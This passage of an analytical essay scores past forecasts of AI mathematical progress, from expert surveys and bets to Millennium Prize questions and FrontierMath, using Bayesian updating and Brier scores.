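In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Panelists who gave high estimates mostly thought better versions of existing language models would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean. Many who gave low estimates thought the current kind of model fundamentally couldn't do it, and some said a solution would need "entirely new architectures". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof a year after the survey.

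### How belief in a blocker enters a forecast

Call anything that would keep the current kind of model from reaching a milestone in time a blocker. A forecaster who isn't sure whether one exists has to mix two forecasts, one for a world with the blocker and one for a world without it. If B is the existence of the blocker and R is the result in question, then

$$P(R) = P(B)\,P(R \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)\,P(R \mid \text{not } B).$$

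Suppose forecasters give R a 10% chance if the blocker exists, since somebody may find a way round it, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. A forecaster who is 50% sure the blocker exists should then give R a 35% chance. One who is 90% sure it exists should say 15%, and one who is 90% sure it doesn't should say 55%. LEAP's experts were about this far apart. For 2030, a quarter of them gave 10% or less, and another quarter gave at least 50%.

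When the result arrives, the forecaster can run the calculation backwards. Of the 35% they had assigned to R, only 5 points came from the world with the blocker, so

$$P(B \mid R) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.14.$$

One result has lowered the probability assigned to the blocker from 50% to 14%. If the deadline had passed without that result, the probability would have risen to 69%.

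Weighted by how likely each update was, 14% and 69% average to 50%, the forecaster's starting belief. This balance fails if the forecaster waits for the result before saying what the blocker is. Suppose the models succeed, and the forecaster then explains that the blocker concerned something deeper and would have permitted this result anyway. Success is now 60% likely with or without the blocker, so the forecaster's belief in the blocker stays at 50%. But if the models had failed, the same person would have moved to 69%. Since their belief can rise but never fall, they should expect, before anyone runs the test, to end up at about 62%. Optimists can make the same mistake by blaming every failure on a bad prompt or an outdated model.

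A narrow blocker is a reasonable hypothesis if someone states it in advance, as Gangloff did when he named the kind of result that would lose him his bet. But fewer failures count as evidence for a narrow blocker than for a broad one. For example, if it allows models to prove famous theorems, a model's failure to prove one is no evidence for it.

Tao's template shows how much a usable statement has to specify. A claim that no model will prove a theorem of a given standard by a given date, with a given budget and no human help, can turn out to be wrong, whereas "models can't do creative mathematics" doesn't rule out any particular result. Even with a specific claim, how far a success should lower the probability that the blocker exists depends on how likely the success was with the blocker and without it, and both are matters of judgement. If the blocker would have allowed the result 40% of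 the time instead of 10%, the same success lowers that probability only from 50% to 40%.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. For N forecasts,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, as *Forecasting AI Forecasting* notes in describing how researchers rank AI forecasters against people. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

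In February 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve, estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Models reached the gold standard in July 2025. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, Christiano's forecast scored 0.85 and Yudkowsky's at most 0.71. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

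Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The hardest problem is usually the sixth, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. But under Christiano's rules, problem 3 would count instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and the system failed problem 3. In 2025 the leading models all failed problem 6. Because of the rule about problem 3, Christiano's 4% scored 0.0016, which is close to perfect.

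A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with an 8% chance should still happen about one time in twelve. Scoring many forecasts helps less than it might, because most of them will be wrong together if AI improves faster than people expect.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers expected the hardest mathematical milestones to be decades away. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 about when AI would be able to do various tasks. The respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish within 22 years, or by about 2045, and of solving long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050.

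The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so an unexpected interest in mathematics among companies can't explain the miss. The wording of the questions did affect the answers. Half the respondents named a year for a given probability, and half gave a probability for a given year. When asked how long it would take machines to outperform people at every task, the two groups differed by a factor of two, with answers of 17 and 34 years. But even halving the 27-year forecast for a Millennium problem would have put a solution in about 2037.

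In December 2024, another survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of that kind (reported in Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The two surveys may have combined their answers differently, but the forecast date had evidently not moved closer despite a year of rapid progress.

Small prediction markets did somewhat better. In July 2025, Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31% chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029, with a median in early 2034. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) still had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof. But only 17 people had answered, and the question requires a system that works independently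 and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* stood at 40% in late 2024, with 223 forecasters. Many of them may have expected AI to take a long time to solve one, but still to do so before people did.

### People who worked on the problem

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, argued in a 2020 position paper that training models to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language could lead to very strong mathematical reasoning. He later said he had been aiming for a superhuman AI mathematician by about 2029, and in 2024 he moved the date to 2026. Todd thinks AI is arguably already beyond human level at solving mathematical problems. If superhuman mathematics also includes building theories, as some mathematicians would insist, Szegedy's revised date looks too early, but his original one could still prove right.

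Tao wrote in 2023 that he expected AI of about 2026 to be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research, if people used it properly and connected it to tools such as proof checkers and internet search. The connection to tools has mattered a lot. With the proof checker Lean, models can produce proofs that mathematicians can rely on. First Proof's referees repeatedly found that models working without it hurried past the hardest step. Tao had treated unreliability as a problem that better tools could fix, and so far he has been right.

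In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Kontorovich (2023) imagined a future close to what happened, though he didn't give a probability. In this "nightmare scenario", AI would produce a dense, incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis a million lines long, and people like him would spend the rest of their lives trying to understand it. The actual proof had 17 million lines. He seems to have been too pessimistic about the effort to understand it, since mathematicians had shorter versions and guides within ten days.

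Daniel Litt has publicly changed his mind. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, the best models can write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* was publishing in 2025. The models must work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt will be the judge. Litt offered odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he thought the models had less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

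Litt's own description is stricter, requiring papers that match "the best few papers published in 2025" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). A model could plausibly meet Besiroglu's standard and miss this one. But by February 2026, Litt wrote that he expected to lose. He also told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the models had done better on First Proof's first batch than he expected. In April, a market on the bet put the models' chance of winning at 63%.

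The unit distance counterexample came the next month. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a person had written it, and he bet against a plateau. But the problem belongs to discrete geometry, though its solution uses number theory. The Riemann hypothesis is number theory, but Alpöge guided the search for months. The bet is still open. Claude's August result on the zeta function comes closest to settling it, since Sumner set the target but supplied none of the mathematics that worked.

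### The fine print on the Millennium question

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster (one of a group with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments), put the probability on LEAP's Millennium question at 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He explains these forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For this question, a problem counts as solved when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, which is why his 2027 probability is close to zero.

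His reading of the rules looks correct. The Navier–Stokes proof appeared in September 2026, so the two-year wait can't end before September 2028. A 10% forecast for 2027 will probably score an excellent 0.01, even if the forecaster was sure that no language model could ever produce such a proof. The outcome of the 2030 question is less certain than the mathematics. The Poincaré conjecture, the only problem to have earned a prize before AI entered the field, took seven years from publication to award. A similar delay would put the Navier–Stokes prize in 2033.

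Mayland's forecast of 40% for 2030 was twice the median of about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. Mayland was influenced most by Demis Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Mayland considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating, but mostly trusted him. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, produced the proof about 20 months after the remark.

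The table lists the forecasts worded clearly enough to compare with events. A forecast without a probability for the period in question has no Brier score.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Probability or date | Result by December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy | 2020 | Superhuman AI mathematician | About 2029 | Arguable | None |
| Christiano | February 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | Yes, July 2025 | 0.85 |
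| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | At least 16% | Yes, July 2025 | At most 0.71 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | Hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | 4% | No, under the stated rule | 0.002 |
| Tao | June 2023 | "Trustworthy co-author" in research | 2026 | Yes, when Lean checks the proofs | None |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Autumn 2023 | Theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today" | 50% by about 2045 | Yes, May 2026 | None |
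| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Autumn 2023 | A problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | 50% by about 2050 | Yes, September 2026 | None |
| Litt | March 2025 | AI writes papers of *Annals* standard by March 2030 | Below 25% | Open | Above 0.56 if he loses |
| LEAP's median expert | August–September 2025 | Millennium problem by 2030 | 20% | Awaiting Clay | 0.64 if yes |
| Mayland | August–September 2025 | Millennium problem by 2030 | 40% | Awaiting Clay | 0.36 if yes |

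### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of original, unpublished problems. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) compare them to problems that might take a doctoral student several days. The main set has three tiers of difficulty, and a separate fourth tier contains problems closer to research. When the benchmark came out in late 2024, leading models solved about 2% of the problems.

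The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study expected models to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought models would reach 90% by then. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sat on the panel, forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. His October 2026 review of the forecasts reports that models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

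A different group got the benchmark almost exactly right over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. The same forecasters were about right on one test of AI research skills, but underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. So forecasters don't always underestimate progress, though their forecasts seem to be more accurate over one year than over several.

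Todd gives two reasons why his own forecast missed. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of the scale, and he now thinks of a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The pace of progress is clearer in odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. Scores of 2%, 40% and 94% correspond to odds of about 0.02, 0.67 and 15.7. The odds rose about 33-fold from the benchmark's launch to the end of 2025 and about 24-fold in the first nine months of 2026, so by this measure the jump from 40% to 94% was only a little faster than the progress before it. A forecast based on adding a fixed number of percentage points each year would have been far too low.

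Forecasters had made a similar mistake before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. They expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the progress as "much faster than predicted".

Problems with known answers may still be a poor guide to research. Epoch AI's companion set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains unsolved problems whose solutions a program could check. Of its 49 problems, He counts five as solved by AI alone. The gap between 94% on the first set and about 10% on the second is large, although problems that have defeated mathematicians should be harder for anyone. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, recorded between the Olympiads of 2025 and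 2026, Litt compared the open problems that AI had solved so far to the easier or middling problems at an Olympiad, a comparison that was out of date within months.

Todd had believed in such a blocker. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. He now calls the estimate "woefully off". The gap existed, but models crossed it much sooner than he expected.

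Todd's wider review finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but were also too slow. He thinks only company leaders mostly expected too much, and by a modest amount. What they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. However, he doesn't score every forecast, and he wrote the review just after an unusually good few months for AI.

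### Statements that models could not do something

Saying that language models "cannot" do something, without qualification, gives it a probability of zero. That forecast scores a perfect 0 while it holds and the worst possible 1 when it fails. Most such claims are hard to score fairly because few people who make them give a date.

In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the Millennium problems, according to LEAP. The Navier–Stokes proof came 15 months later. Few people would have taken "very far away" to mean 15 months, though the phrase gave no date. Litt's July 2025 remark about the Riemann hypothesis was a weaker claim, since a proof can arrive within 16 months without having been "clearly on the horizon".

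Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, proposed a more exact limit. They argued that the AI results of the time came from brute-force search, and that such methods can decide only statements of low logical complexity. A typical example is the claim that some object exists that can be checked once found. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is more complex because it has three alternating quantifiers: for every constant c, there is an algorithm that, for every input, finishes within the time c allows. Dean and Naibo were describing the systems of 2024, so the refutation doesn't make them wrong about those, but it does show that the restriction didn't carry over to the systems of 2026.

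One LEAP panelist who specialised in the subject wrote that the current generation of AI didn't seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". The panelist said it could get new results with known techniques, but that a top mathematician would find those results easy. This was a reasonable description of the evidence in September 2025, but it was a mistake to use it as a forecast for 2030.

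Some doubts concern what success would mean. Traders on Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* put the probability at 18% in September 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) The question's creator had until recently thought that solving whatever a team of Fields medalists could solve would require AGI. If that were true, a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis should also be able to run an office, and no model yet meets Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The famous proofs are stronger evidence against the idea that hard mathematics needs general intelligence than they are evidence that AGI has arrived.

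Some negative forecasts have not been proved wrong. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Zahavy's claim about abduction also still stands, because nobody has yet run a fair test of it. People tend to remember the failed negative forecasts better, because there is little reason to quote the others again.

### Errors of optimism

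Optimists have a longer history of wrong forecasts about mathematics. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, a forecast Dean and Naibo quote. No computer had done so by the late 1960s, and if "important" is read strictly, it took more than 60 years.

A more recent error was corrected within days. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5's search was useful because some of the papers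 were hard to find, but searching the literature is a different skill from proving theorems.

False reports like this make true ones weaker evidence. The forecaster in the earlier example gave a success a 10% chance with a blocker and 60% without one. If there is also a 30% chance that somebody announces a success when models fail, the chance of an announcement is 37% with the blocker and 72% without it. An announcement alone should then lower the probability of a blocker from 50% to about 34%, whereas a confirmed success would lower it to about 14%. A Lean proof whose formal statement matches the problem removes most of the doubt about correctness, but it can't show that nobody had proved the theorem before.

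One of Todd's forecasts also looks too high now. He expected the leading AI companies' combined annual revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

### The dialogue on short timelines

In February 2025, Abram Demski asked on LessWrong for examples of new insights from language models. That July, he discussed the future of AI there with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a dialogue called *Do confident short timelines make sense?* People with short timelines expect AGI within a few years. Benson-Tilsen didn't rule that out, but he thought many people were much too confident about it.

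His main objection is that rising benchmark scores don't show whether models can form ideas. A person who solves a hard problem has usually had to form some of the ideas along the way, so we rightly take the solution as a sign of a general ability to form them. But models learn from a vast record of ideas that people have already formed, so they can pass the same test without that ability.

Demski put more weight on the methods that already worked. Reasoning training lets a model work out consequences of what people already know, including many that nobody has worked out. Developers can also train against each weakness that critics point out. Each fix may be narrow, but enough of them might produce a system that can do AI research, and that system could work on the remaining weaknesses.

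Much of the disagreement is about whether the models' remaining weaknesses have separate causes. If they do, developers can fix them one by one. If they all come from an inability to form new ideas, these fixes won't supply that ability, and new weaknesses will keep appearing wherever the training data runs out.

Events since then have supported Demski on most of the specific weaknesses people named in 2025, including long projects, careful proofs and famous open problems. They have tested Benson-Tilsen's central claim less. A model without the ability he describes might still solve many famous problems, because mathematicians have already supplied most of the concepts. If models had a 40% chance of such a success without the ability and a 60% chance with it, one success would lower the probability that they lack it only from 50% to 40%. Several successes would lower it further, but not as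 fast as if each were independent, because if known ideas are enough to solve one famous problem, they are probably enough to solve others.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in his lecture at that July's International Congress of Mathematicians that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. According to Klainerman, the prediction covered proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proving theorems. Tsimerman therefore expects AI to close the gap in inventing concepts about as quickly as it closed the gap in proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because of its effect on young mathematicians. He expects that major improvements in AI will need new ideas from people for the foreseeable future.

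Hassabis was reported in October to expect AGI within two or three years, and said he was "updating nearer and nearer". His standard for AGI is the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed the 1911 test as one way to check for it. By that standard, he is in effect predicting that by about 2029 a model will be able to make the kind of jump that Zahavy considers structurally impossible for language models.

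The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast allows for today's models lacking some of a researcher's abilities, but it requires AI to help find whatever is missing. METR's staff found none of the model-designed tests useful, so choosing what to investigate could be the obstacle. Still, Todd judges that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he reviewed.

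LEAP's experts are much more cautious. In spring 2026 they gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, and superforecasters gave 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more practically than Hassabis does, as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

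The experts also forecast how the best model would do on METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. They expected it to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May, so most of the progress they expected over the year happened within a few weeks.

Their caution may rest on weaknesses outside mathematics. In the 2025 survey, the median expert expected only 20% of the panel to call memory a serious limitation in 2030, and 30% to call reasoning one. The figure rose to 50% for physical skill and for generalising to unfamiliar situations. It was highest, at 55%, for metacognition and continual learning, meaning a model's ability to know what it doesn't know and to keep acquiring skills on its own. One panelist saw no way to fix that with reinforcement learning. If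 these weaknesses are the main obstacles to AGI, models could keep proving famous theorems for years without bringing it much closer. The first test of this will be the AI Futures Project's forecast that AI able to replace the best AI researchers will probably exist by the end of 2027.
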